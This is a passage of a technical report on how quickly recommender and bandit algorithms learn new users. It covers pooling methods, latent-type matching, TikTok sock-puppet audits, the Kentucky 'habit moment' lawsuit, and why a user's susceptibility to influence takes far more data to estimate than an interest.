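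The researchers built simulated users from the records of 41 sedentary adults in an earlier six-week trial. Each simulated study had 32 users, who joined over several weeks and stayed for ten weeks each. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps a user took in the half hour after each decision. Users all responded alike in one version, fell into two groups with opposite needs in another, and varied smoothly in a third.

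Full pooling did very well when everyone was alike and worse as people differed more. The person-specific method learned so slowly that it came close to full pooling only in the smoothly varying population, where people differed most. IntelligentPooling had 26% lower regret than Gang of Bandits, which represented the state of the art in these simulations. Gang of Bandits needs information in advance about which users resemble each other, and the researchers gave it an imprecise version, as it would have in practice.

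In the population with two groups, a walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other. In the remaining situations, a brief prompt to get up was better. IntelligentPooling sent the walking suggestion 59% of the time to the first group and 36% to the second, a difference of 23 points. The difference was 22 points for Gang of Bandits, 16 for the person-specific method and 3 for full pooling. Because the researchers kept every sending probability between 10% and 80%, even a perfect policy would have produced a difference of only about 35 points. IntelligentPooling's partial pooling achieved roughly two thirds of that maximum, averaged over ten weeks that included the time it spent learning.

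These results probably overstate the method's performance a little. The simulated responses came from a formula much like the one IntelligentPooling assumes, and real people's responses may not follow it.

Pooling can also help when people's responses change over time. In another simulation, users grew tired of the messages, and from the seventh week the messages did harm. The researchers added a term, shared across all users, for time since joining. In the tenth week, their algorithm still sent messages 30% of the time to the users who had joined first, but only 6% of the time to those who had joined last, because by then it had data from earlier users showing that the messages became harmful. The person-specific method sent messages to the last group 59% of the time.

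In the live pilot, ten people used the system for 90 days, with data from ten earlier participants in the same trial added to theirs. The app had up to 450 chances to send each person a suggestion, but only about 23% were usable because people were often already active or out of reach. That left roughly 100 observations per person. When the researchers later ran all three methods on the recorded data, the person-specific method's estimates barely moved from their starting values. IntelligentPooling's estimates did move, and they differed between people. One user showed little sign of being helped by suggestions, and full pooling might have sent that person too many.

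Participants took more steps after a suggestion than at times when the app sent none. But the algorithm timed suggestions partly by their predicted effect, and the pilot had no comparison group. Tomkins and colleagues claim only that the method is feasible and say larger studies would have to show whether it improves health.

### When the assumed population is wrong

A population model helps with a new user only if it describes that user reasonably well. Over a long run, almost any starting belief works if it gives some probability to the truth, because the user's own data eventually outweigh it. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a news site may get only a few chances to recommend articles before a new visitor leaves, which is too few to correct a poor starting belief.

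They measure the error in a prior by its total variation distance ε from the true population, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If a user's rates never differ by more than B, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most this much reward over H interactions:

loss ≤ 2H² × ε × B

One factor of H arises because the wrong prior can alter each choice, and each altered choice changes the data behind later ones. The probability that the history differs from the one the correct prior would have produced is therefore at most about 2Hε. The other factor arises because the recommender can then lose up to B in every interaction.

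The researchers also construct populations for which the loss does grow as H²ε, but those examples need far more options than interactions, and ordinary errors cause much smaller losses. Suppose the app's average for cooking is off by one point, with a spread of 0.10. The distance is then about 4%, and over 100 interactions the theorem would allow a loss of hundreds of clips, more than the app could possibly lose. In the simple model, the mistake shifts the app's estimate for Dana by less than one point and affects only choices between nearly equal options.

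For a user unlike anyone in the assumed population, pooling is worse than using only that user's own data. Suppose Dana would finish 90% of cooking clips, while the assumed population has an average of 50% and a spread of 0.10. After 25 responses, her own data would put her near 90%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The pooled estimate would be around 70%, and would need about 175 responses to come within 5 points of her true rate. If the assumed spread were 0.02, it would need more than 4,000.

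Pooling does even more harm if it keeps the app from trying the option Dana would like. Suppose instead that she finishes half of cooking clips, like everyone else, but would finish 90% of magic clips. The population average for magic is 20%, and the app assumes a spread of 0.05 for both. Thompson sampling shows her magic only when its draw for magic beats its draw for cooking, which at the start happens about once in 90,000 interactions, or half a year of heavy use. The chance falls further as more data narrows the app's estimate for cooking. An unpooled bandit would have tried magic in the first few rounds.

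A common remedy is to make the app choose some clips at random. If it did this for 1% of its choices, picking among twenty kinds of clip, a heavy user would see one magic clip every four days. The algorithm would still take over three months to start choosing magic regularly, because the assumed spread is so narrow. A better remedy is a population model that allows for a few people who love magic, so that a couple of finished clips are enough to suggest that Dana is one of them. A platform with millions of users has the data to build such a model, but only for combinations of tastes or weaknesses that some earlier users have shown.

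## How quickly can a new user be matched to known kinds of user?

Suppose a platform has sorted its past users into 64 types and measured how often each type finishes every kind of clip. If Dana belongs to one of these types, the platform only has to identify which one to predict her response to the whole catalogue, rather than estimate her response to cooking, football and everything else separately. A newcomer is much quicker to place under this model than under the hierarchical one, because it allows only 64 kinds of people, while the hierarchical model lets people differ by any amount.

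### The cost of identifying a type

If Dana's responses were perfectly predictable, six could be enough, since each could halve the number of candidates. *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (Bresler and Karzand, 2017) proves a limit of this kind. With K types of user (K now counts types, not options), a recommender can't tell whom a user resembles until that user has rated about log₂(K) items. Until then, its recommendations are hardly better than random.

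Real responses are noisy, so the app has to track a probability for each type. These all start at 1/K. After each response, the app multiplies each type's probability by the chance that someone of that type would have responded that way, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose people of Dana's type finish 30% of some kind of clip, and people of a rival type finish 50%. When Dana swipes such a clip away, the odds on her true type against the rival are multiplied by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. When she finishes one, they are multiplied by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. She swipes more often than she finishes, so the odds drift towards the truth. The average change in their logarithm per response is

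D = 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) = 0.082

This is the KL divergence between the two predictions, the same measure as in Lai and Robbins's bound. After n responses, the odds on one rival are roughly e^(−nD), and those on all the rivals together are roughly K × e^(−nD). The app can stop when this total falls to the error it allows, δ, which gives

n ≈ ln(K/δ) / D

With 64 types and an allowed error of 5%, matching a new user takes about 87 interactions. If the types' predictions are 10% and 50%, D rises to 0.37 and the number of interactions falls to about 19. Doubling the number of types adds ln(2)/D interactions, which is about 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. The number of interactions needed doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue.

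For most feeds the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that every response counts against all 63 rivals at once, which could happen only if the app had already guessed the right type and was showing clips that set it apart. Usually a clip divides the types into groups, and a response can't separate Dana's type from others in the same group. If every clip leaves some types at 30% and the rest at 50%, a standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, puts the minimum at about 180 interactions for 95% accuracy:

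| 64 types, 5% error | 30% against 50% | 10% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from ln(K/δ)/D | 87 | 19 |
| Added by doubling the types | 8 | 2 |
| Minimum if each clip only divides the types into two groups | 180 | 37 |
| Added by doubling the types | 31 | 6 |

These are averages, and individual users vary widely by chance. In the 87-interaction case, about one user in six would by that point have supplied no more than half the evidence needed against a given rival kind. A heavy user reaches 180 interactions in less than a day and a typical TikTok user in two days, but an app that sends five notifications a day would need five weeks. By comparison, finding the best of twenty kinds of clip from Dana's data alone took at least 2,100 interactions in the earlier example.

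### Matching a user to types the system already has

In a latent bandit problem, the algorithm has the response rates for each type of user but isn't told which type the current user is. *Latent Bandits* (Maillard and Mannor, 2014) covers cases ranging from known response rates to completely unknown ones. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) gives two practical algorithms for platforms that have learned the types from past data. The first keeps a list of types that are consistent with the user's responses and shows the option with the highest predicted reward under any of them. It removes a type from the list if the user's responses keep falling short of that type's predicted rewards. The second, Thompson sampling over types, picks a type at random according to the current probability of each and shows the option with the highest predicted reward for that type.

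They prove that regret over n interactions grows at most as √(Kn), up to a logarithmic factor. For an ordinary bandit, the number of options replaces K in this bound. If the platform's description of the types is wrong, with predicted rates off by as much as ε, the bound rises by 2nε. An error of five percentage points could therefore mean up to ten fewer finished clips per hundred, and this loss may not shrink however long Dana uses the app.

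Hong and colleagues saw this in a test with film ratings. They sorted 1,353 users of the MovieLens site into five types and simulated responses from the users' actual ratings, with 20 films to choose from in each round. Both algorithms adapted to users faster than LinUCB, which had to learn each user's weights separately. Another version treated the types as approximate, allowing each type's preferences to vary about as much as its members differed. It did better still, especially for the tenth of users with the worst results.

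Young and Leith (2023), in *High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits*, grouped users from Netflix and two other rating datasets, then asked simulated new users to rate the items that would best distinguish the groups. After 25 ratings, the algorithm identified the right group for 98% of new users when the Netflix users were divided into 16 groups, and for 91% when they were divided into 32. On Goodreads book ratings, accuracy with 32 groups was 80%. A rating from 1 to 5 can carry much more information than a finished clip, which helps explain why so few ratings were enough.

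When the algorithm gave more weight to immediate enjoyment, its accuracy in matching newcomers to the 32 Netflix groups fell from 91% to 83%, but regret fell by more than half. The simulation favours the method because Young and Leith generated every newcomer from one of the groups, so the 91% applies only to people who belong to one of them.

### Finding the types

The types of user have to be discovered before a system can match anyone to them. *Clustered Bandits* (2012) proposes exploring with an initial set of users, clustering them, and matching later users to the clusters, which is close to how many recommenders work. The theory is harder. According to *Optimal Algorithms for Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure* (2023), Maillard and Mannor's guarantees covered special cases, such as known rates or known group membership, and left open the general problem in which both are unknown.

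*Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) presents CLUB, an algorithm that groups users while the system is running. CLUB starts with all users linked in one network and keeps a separate estimate of each user's weights. It cuts the link between two users when their estimates differ by more than the uncertainty in those estimates can explain. Users who remain connected form a group, and CLUB uses the whole group's data to choose recommendations for each member.

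CLUB assumes that members of a group have identical weights and that the weights of different groups are at least a distance γ apart. In the long run, its regret depends on the number of groups instead of the number of users. But the proven bound also includes a term for sorting each user into a group, which grows with the number of features divided by γ². The researchers suspect that their proof technique causes the dependence on γ². Even so, CLUB can separate Dana from unlike users only after it has a fair amount of data from Dana.

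"Online Clustering of Bandits" tested CLUB, an algorithm that groups similar users, on two datasets of about 1,900 users each, with 50,000 recommendations per dataset, or roughly 27 per user. On data from the music service Last.fm, CLUB beat both a single bandit shared by all users and a separate bandit for each user. On bookmarks from Delicious, the separate bandits clearly beat CLUB. Many Last.fm users listened to the same popular artists, whereas bookmarks were more particular to each user. Apparently, even a couple of dozen interactions with one person can be more useful than a group's data if the group is a poor match.

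Bresler, Chen and Shah (2014) analyse the older technique of recommending what similar users liked in *A Latent Source Model for Online Collaborative Filtering*. Their model has k types of user and m items, and the system can show each item to a user only once. Occasionally, the system has all users rate the same randomly chosen items so that it can compare users. After a learning period that grows little faster than log(km), nearly all its recommendations are items the user is likely to enjoy.

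The guarantee requires well-separated types, identical tastes within each type, a number of users at least in proportion to k × m, and no items that a user likes about half the time. If Δ is the smallest distance between any liking rate and one half, the learning period grows at least as fast as 1/Δ⁴. If every rate is 60% or 40%, for example, Δ is 0.1, and two users of the same type agree about an item 52% of the time, while two users with opposite tastes agree 48% of the time. Comparing two noisy users gives a much weaker signal than comparing one noisy user with a known average, so a platform with well-estimated types can place a new user much faster.

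### Shared factors instead of types

A person may be a mixture of types, as Dana would be if she shared her taste in food with one group and her sense of humour with another. A low-rank representation allows for this by describing each person with r coordinates, one for each of r shared factors that the platform learns from other users. These coordinates determine all d of the person's feature weights in the linear bandit. Types are a special case in which only a few combinations of coordinates occur.

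If six factors capture the differences between users as well as 50 features did, the earlier formula's maximum standard error after 100 responses falls from 35 to 12 percentage points.

*Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits* (2024) gives a method for learning such factors from short records of past users, and bounds the regret of a bandit that uses them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

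R(T) ≤ r√T × (1 + √(dT/(rN)))

where N is the size of the past dataset, or the ordinary d√T if that is smaller. The second term in the bracket is the price of having learned the factors imperfectly. For 50 features, six factors and 100 interactions, it adds 91% with a thousand past records, but only 3% with a million.

With factors, the app must estimate r continuous numbers for Dana rather than pick from a short list of types. The amount of data it needs again grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

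Most of these methods also treat a user's type or coordinates as fixed. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) lets the type change from one interaction to the next, with probabilities the system has estimated from earlier data. This might suit someone whose viewing habits change after midnight, but the app then has to keep checking which type the user currently is.

### Two recent tests with newcomers

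*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, February 2026) applied the idea to AI assistants. Its system, CAPE, learns which preferences occur together, for example that people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions. It then asks a new user a few questions, choosing each one to learn as much as possible given the earlier answers, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

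The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE could ask about 15 preferences, of which a typical user cared about two to four. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8 after five questions. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5.

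However, an assistant that asked nothing and catered to the average user scored between 72 and 82, depending on the subject, and about 75.5 overall. Five well-chosen questions therefore gained only about five points. Choosing them adaptively instead of at random saved one question. The learned correlations mattered more, because without them performance stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. The simulated users also stated their preferences outright and consistently, which users of a video feed may not do.

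Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues report a test with real people in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (September 2026). Their system chose ten quiz questions a day for students in a 25-day campus game, and its reward was a correct answer. They had derived 23 groups of users from 859 players of an earlier round. The system used registration data to estimate each newcomer's probability of belonging to each group, and began to revise those probabilities once the newcomer had answered ten questions.

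Of 713 registrants, 356 received questions from the system and 357 received random ones. Between the early and late parts of the game, the share of correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points in the first group and fell by 1.7 in the second. But this comparison covers only the 52 people from the four largest categories of registrants who had answered enough questions in both periods. Among all 96 people with enough answers, the difference between the groups was 3.3 points instead of 6.2, and could easily be due to chance. The two groups were about equally likely to take part. The trial therefore provides little evidence that matching helped.

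The accompanying simulations better show when matching goes wrong. In one, people with the same registration data belonged to two hidden types with opposite preferences, one about twice as common as the other. For the minority type, a system that started with no history averaged 0.64 correct answers per question. Using old data to assign everyone permanently to the more likely type lowered that to 0.51. The researchers' system, which also used the old data but kept revising its probabilities, raised it only to 0.65.

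### Personality from Facebook Likes

*Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly a pretrained model can characterize a person. The study used Facebook Likes and answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire from tens of thousands of volunteers. Once the model had learned how Likes relate to personality scores, it could predict a new person's scores from their Likes alone.

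The model predicting people's questionnaire scores needed about 10 Likes to match the accuracy of a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The gains from additional Likes shrink quickly, as one would expect when a few dozen signals are enough to tell roughly what kind of user someone is. With an average of 227 Likes per person, the model's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements.

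These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only 31% of the variation in people's questionnaire scores. The figures for colleagues and spouses came from a meta-analysis of earlier studies, not from people who knew these volunteers. A Like is a deliberate choice from an enormous range of pages and is probably more informative about someone than watching a clip to the end, so 10 Likes aren't equivalent to 10 interactions with a feed. The model predicted traits, so to use them for influence, a system would still have to learn how each trait relates to, for instance, people's responses to a countdown clock.

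### What people don't share

Matching identifies what Dana has in common with other users. Suppose two kinds of clip are equally popular, the between-person spread is 0.10, and types account for half of the variance in people's true rates. By the formulas for pooled data, the app gains 4.0 finished clips per hundred if it knows Dana's type, compared with 5.6 if it knows her rates exactly. Without knowing her type, it would need 25 observations of her with each kind of clip to gain as much.

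Learning how Dana differs from others of her type takes longer than matching her to the type. To reach a gain of 5.0, the app needs about 75 observations of each kind from her, compared with 100 if it had no types. The type by definition doesn't predict these differences, and the response noise is as large as before.

Bayes' rule raises the probability of whichever type predicts Dana best, even if none predicts her well, so the app can become almost certain of her type and still be wrong about her in some respect. If earlier users who were awake after midnight bought no more when they saw a clock, all 64 types will predict that the same is true of Dana. To find out whether it is, the app would have to show her clocks on nights when she is awake after midnight and record what she buys.

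## How fast do working recommenders fit a new user?

The estimates that a platform could match a new user to a type within a few dozen to a few hundred interactions rest on invented response rates. Researchers have tested real recommenders in two main ways. Some hide most of each existing user's record and measure how much worse the predictions become. Others open new accounts on a platform and count how many videos appear before the feed changes.

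### Shortening a user's history

Recommender researchers commonly discard users with very short histories before testing a model, and they rarely explain their cutoff. *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, a study by Gusak and his co-authors of where the cutoff should be, found 65 papers at one leading conference between 2022 and 2024 that mentioned such a filter, none of which explained the cutoff it used.

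The researchers used four datasets, covering film ratings, beer reviews, activity on the design site Behance, and Amazon beauty products. They trained four models on earlier data and then left them unchanged. For each test user, they drew a few interactions at random from that person's past, hid the rest, and had the model recommend ten items. They scored each list on whether it included the item the person chose next and how near the top it was. They repeated this with longer and longer histories and used the slope of the accuracy curve to find where it levelled off.

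For films, it levelled off after 4 to 6 interactions, depending on the model. This took 8 to 10 interactions for beers and 6 to 10 for Behance. For beauty products, three of the models needed 4 interactions, and the fourth, which reads a history in order, needed 12. On every dataset, that model needed at least as many interactions as any of the others.

The models can fit a new user from so few interactions because they have already learned from thousands of other people which choices go together, as in matching users to known types.

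But a curve levels off when a model can no longer use extra data to improve its guesses, and this can happen while its accuracy is still far from perfect. Suppose a model's ten recommendations include the next film for 5% of users when it has one past choice to go on, 15% when it has six, and 16% when it has sixty. Its accuracy has levelled off after six choices, but it still misses the next film for 84% of users. The researchers suggest that long histories may dilute the most informative choices. A better model might go on learning from data that these four could not use.

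The test users were also not newcomers. The film site's users had rated 166 films on average, and six films drawn at random from that many probably reveal more than the first six someone rates in one sitting. A rating or a review is more informative than a swipe. The figure of 12 for beauty products rests on a minority of customers, because the average customer in that dataset had fewer than nine interactions. The thresholds indicate how soon the worst of the cold start is over in systems where the user picks from a catalogue.

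### Counting videos on TikTok

A sock-puppet audit tests a platform with automated accounts that follow a script. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 such accounts that appeared to be in the United States between June and August 2024. Each bot was scripted to favor gaming, food, or both. A language model determined from each video's description and hashtags whether it matched the bot's assigned interests. If it did, the bot liked the video, watched it again one to three times, and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot watched 5% to 10% of the video and scrolled on. Each bot went through about 500 videos a day for roughly a week.

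The researchers then used a statistical method to find the point where the rate of matching videos shifted. They took this as the moment when the algorithm had detected the bot's interest. On average, it came after 66 videos for gaming bots, 140 for food bots and 93 for bots with both interests. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming bots and bots with both interests, and 52% for food bots.

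Watching 66 to 140 videos takes about 9 to 19 minutes at 8 seconds each, or 33 to 70 minutes at 30 seconds each. Someone who watches 90 videos a day, the median among the TikTok users who donated their data, would watch that many by the first or second day.

The feed starts to change at that point, but the full change takes longer. Around then, the share of matching videos rose by about 0.9 percentage points per video for gaming bots and 0.5 for food bots. If the share started near 5% and kept rising at that pace, it would reach its eventual level after roughly another 70 videos for gaming and 90 for food.

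The counts include every video the bot saw, and few of the early ones could have matched its interest. If one in twenty did, a gaming bot had reacted to only about three gaming videos when its feed began to shift, and a food bot to about seven food videos. In that case, much of the delay came from waiting for relevant videos to appear. Baumann and colleagues chose gaming and food because both are common on TikTok. If a topic accounts for one video in 500, a new user may not see it at all on the first day, unless the algorithm recommends it based on something else the user watched.

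TikTok removed the bots that had no interests, so the researchers had no neutral baseline and compared the groups with each other instead. Food videos made up 52% of the food bots' feeds and 2% to 4% of the feeds of the first few gaming bots, so the effect is large even if the exact baseline is uncertain. The bots with both interests reacted to the two topics in the same way, but in the researchers' model of the later phase, their feed was 49% gaming, 18% food and a third neither. An algorithm can evidently fit one of a person's interests quickly and serve another much less.

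In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test on the Android app. Their program liked videos that a classifier judged to be on a chosen topic and skipped the rest. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled. An account that liked sport videos had received twice as many as the control. The program then skipped the next 50 videos, but the feed kept serving the chosen topic at about the same rate.

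Le and colleagues also tried to steer the feed by mood. One account liked sad videos whatever their subject, and its feed showed no visible difference from the control. When the program liked videos that were both sad and about a particular subject, such as cats or mental health, matching content rose to 1.5 to 2 times the control's level, and for mental health it later reached three times. Le and colleagues suspect that the algorithm sorts by topic before it sorts by mood. But they ran each condition only once, and their classifier got the mood wrong for about one video in five, so the sad account's likes may not have signaled a consistent preference for sadness. Still, a system can learn quickly only about what its description of videos and users captures. That includes interests, but knowing a person's interests is not the same as knowing their susceptibilities.

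### What real users' histories show

The best evidence on real people is *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, the study of 220 users' timelines. A video counted as personalized if it was linked to something in the user's earlier behaviour. For example, it might share a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos the user had liked or watched to the end, or come from a creator whose video the user had liked.

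Some videos would pass such a test by chance. To find out how many, the researchers shuffled videos between users, which removes any real personalization, and about 20% still passed. After correcting for these chance matches, they estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos were personalized, rather than a little over half.

The share climbed at first and was fairly stable after about 100 videos. This seems to agree with the bot results, but the early rise is weak evidence of how fast the algorithm learns, because it also appeared in the shuffled timelines, where there was nothing to learn. The stable level after 100 videos is more informative, because it suggests that the next 900 did not make the feed much more personal by this measure.

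In the most personalized quarter of users, 74% of videos passed the test, compared with 31% in the least personalized quarter. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. The researchers concluded that likes and follows drive personalization most. But the test itself uses likes and follows, so when a person likes many videos, later ones have more chances to pass, whatever the algorithm does.

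### When the feed doesn't serve what it could have learned

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account searched for its assigned topic (US politics, vaccination, climate change or the flat-earth theory), then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. Sixty-four of the accounts took a side on their topic. Half of these also searched for cooking, a neutral topic, in the same way, and the other half just watched any cooking videos that came up later. The remaining four accounts followed both sides of US politics and skipped cooking videos. After a day's wait, every account scrolled through its feed for about an hour a day, for up to 15 days.

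In the audit, when accounts had searched for both cooking and a polarising topic, videos of interest quickly rose to around 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. The audit can't show how long the algorithm takes to discover an interest, because the accounts signalled theirs before they started scrolling.

Accounts that had searched only for a polarising topic received very different numbers of videos on it, depending on the topic. There were eight accounts per topic. Over the whole period, the politics accounts received a total of 5,117 political videos, while the flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126, and the climate accounts six. The political videos also matched the accounts' stance, with only occasional videos from the other side.

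All these accounts had given the same strong signal by searching for, finishing, liking and bookmarking 25 videos, so a shortage of data about the user can't explain why one topic took over the feed and another vanished. Popularity doesn't fully explain it either, since Pecher and colleagues found that hashtags about vaccines and about US politics were used on a similar scale. TikTok may hold back topics that attract misinformation, or cooking may have crowded them out once the accounts began watching it. Auditors see only what the feed serves, so when an account gets no climate videos, they can't tell whether the algorithm missed the interest or detected it and served something else.

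### Are bots easier to learn than people?

A bot reacts to every matching video in the same way and dismisses everything else, so its responses are far more informative than a person's. Suppose people who like gaming finish 50% of gaming clips and other people finish 30%. By the formula used for matching types, each gaming clip adds an average of 0.087 to the logarithm of the odds that the viewer is a gaming fan. Starting from even odds, the app needs about 34 gaming clips to reach 20 to 1. Now suppose a bot likes and rewatches 99% of gaming clips, and other accounts do so for 10%. Each clip then adds an average of 2.2, so one or two clips are enough to reach the same odds.

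If gaming makes up one clip in twenty, the app would recognize the bot's interest in gaming after 20 to 40 videos and the person's after nearly 700. A real feed would need fewer than 700, because it would show more gaming at the first signs of interest, and because watch time is more informative than whether the clip was finished. But the bot's signal is still clearer than the person's. Even the quarter of the 220 real users with the most personalized feeds liked only one video in seven on average, while Baumann's gaming bots liked about two in three and followed the creator each time.

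People also get distracted, and they watch things they dislike. If someone lets a clip run while making tea, the app records that she watched it to the end. Her interests may change with the time of day or the people she is with, while a bot keeps the same one or two interests all week.

Other differences make a real user easier to learn about than a script. Her phone supplies a language and a location, and she may arrive through a friend's link. She comments, searches and lingers, and her habits probably resemble those of millions of earlier users more closely than a script's do. Pecher and colleagues warn that TikTok may treat new automated accounts differently and explore more with them. The figure of 66 to 140 videos is best read as the number TikTok took to respond to a very clear signal about a common topic. TikTok might learn a person's tastes nearly as quickly if they are clear. The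 audits give no figure for someone with mixed or unusual tastes.

### How long an audit's findings last

It is also somewhat unclear which of the bots' signals influenced their feeds. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) compared the feeds of paired accounts in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair performed an action, such as liking certain videos, while the other only scrolled. Following a creator had the largest effect, more than liking videos or watching them for longer.

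Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat that audit and parts of the 220-user study in January and February 2025. It took them about nine person-months. Some of the original code was missing or incomplete, and TikTok's web pages had changed and kept changing. TikTok banned five of their bots during the work and 15 more afterwards. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in 2021.

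Unlike in the earlier results, watching had the strongest effect, particularly when a bot played a video several times. At first, accounts that liked videos on chosen topics got fewer of them, and the share rose steeply only after about 1,000 videos. Taken at face value, that is many times slower than the onset Baumann and colleagues had measured half a year before.

The audit's result on likes probably should not be taken at face value, because TikTok's recommender may never have received the likes. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The data included an almost complete record of what the bots had watched, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected.

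Baumann's and Pecher's bots also used the website. If their likes and follows were also lost, TikTok inferred the gaming bots' interest from viewing time alone, by comparing videos they played two or more times with videos they skipped after a few seconds. That would make the bots more like people than their scripts suggest, since everyone who opens the app produces viewing times.

When Mosnar and colleagues counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, location appeared to affect the feed much less than under a stricter measure. Their broad sets of topics filled about 36% of the feed, close to the 30% to 50% for real users and well below the 67% for the gaming bots. Part of the gap with the bots may come from how a match was defined.

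In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business and announced that it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Baumann's bots and most of Pecher's accounts had finished running by then, so the older figures don't show whether the retrained feed fits new users faster or slower than the old one.

### Updating within minutes

A feed can change during a single session without any change to the model behind it. Many models take the user's recent history as an input, so each new response changes the next recommendation. The models in the shortened-history tests worked this way, and their recommendations improved as the history grew, without retraining between tests.

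The other way is to update the model itself while people are using it. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, which created TikTok, described such a system, called Monolith. It stores a separate set of learned numbers for each user and each item. As people respond to recommendations, a training process pairs each response with the information the system had when it made the recommendation, and adjusts the numbers accordingly. Every few minutes, Monolith copies the changed numbers to the servers that choose what to show. About once a day, it also refreshes the parts of the model that all users share.

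Fast updating removes the delay before a system can use Dana's responses, but it does not reduce the number of responses the system needs. If an app ignored her recent history and retrained its model only overnight, watching 140 videos in one evening would not change her recommendations until the next day. With either method of fast updating, her responses in the first half-hour can change what the app recommends in the second.

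The user's response can still be slow to arrive. A swipe reaches the system within seconds, but a purchase may come days after the recommendation that prompted it, and the system can't train on it until then. A feed that collects viewing time therefore learns sooner, and from more data, than a recommender that relies on purchases.

### The "habit moment"

Kentucky's October 2024 lawsuit against TikTok alleges that users reach a "habit moment" when they watch 260 or more videos in the first week of having an account, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Staff allegedly presented the figure in meetings about how to keep more users. The lawsuit followed an investigation by a group of states and quoted internal TikTok documents, which faulty redaction left readable until a judge sealed the complaint.

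Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, quote the investigators' conclusion that an average user "is likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes. That figure is 260 videos multiplied by 8 seconds, the length of some of the shortest clips. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take over two hours, and the alleged definition allows a week to watch them, or about 37 a day. The word "addicted" is the investigators'; TikTok allegedly used the term "habit".

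The figure measures when people start coming back, not when the algorithm has learned what they like. The two could be connected, since a feed that fits well gives people a reason to return. But if TikTok got the figure by comparing users who stayed with users who left, it may partly reflect who liked the app from the start.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits for minors, and called it irresponsible to publish material that was under a court seal.

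The Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let the case proceed in February 2026, 13 months after TikTok asked for dismissal. WKMS's *Kentucky TikTok lawsuit calling app harmful to teens can move forward* (2026) reports that the judge rejected TikTok's arguments that the court had no jurisdiction and that the First Amendment barred the suit. She also held that the state had presented enough facts for its claim that TikTok designed the app to exploit young users' developmental vulnerabilities, according to LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed*. The ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, so it did not establish that the 260-video figure is right or what it measures.

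Two other passages in the complaint are more directly about the algorithm. According to an internal document reported by Allyn and colleagues, TikTok places users in "filter bubbles" after 30 minutes of use in one sitting. At 8 to 30 seconds a video, that is 60 to 225 videos, which overlaps with the range in Baumann's audit. They also quote an employee who tested the feed with an account that followed several sources of sad and painful content, and reported reaching a "negative" bubble in 20 minutes. Following those sources first gave the algorithm a strong hint, and neither passage gives TikTok's criteria for deciding that a user was in a bubble.

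## Why is a susceptibility harder to learn than an interest?

TikTok's feed began to change for the scripted accounts after 66 to 140 videos, but the app had learned an interest, not a susceptibility. An interest is a level, such as the share of cooking clips that Dana finishes. A susceptibility is the difference between what she does when something is used to influence her and what she would have done without it. The app can record only one of these on any occasion, so it has to estimate the other from different occasions.

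### The price of a difference

Suppose the app has n responses from Dana, each with noise σ. If they all measure one level, their average has a variance of σ²/n. To measure the effect of a clock, the app has to show it in half of the cases and leave it out in the other half, then subtract one average from the other:

variance of the difference = σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

The app estimates a susceptibility by subtracting one average from another. Each average has only half the data, which doubles its variance, and subtracting them adds their variances, so the same precision takes four times as much data. If the effect is also half as large as the level the app would otherwise estimate, the app has to halve the standard error too, which quadruples the data again, to sixteen times as much.

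With σ = 0.5, for example, 100 responses give an estimate of Dana's finishing rate for cooking with a standard error of 5 points. That is enough to detect, with some confidence, that she is 10 points above the average user. Detecting a 5-point effect of an influence with the same confidence requires a standard error of 2.5 points, which takes 1,600 responses.

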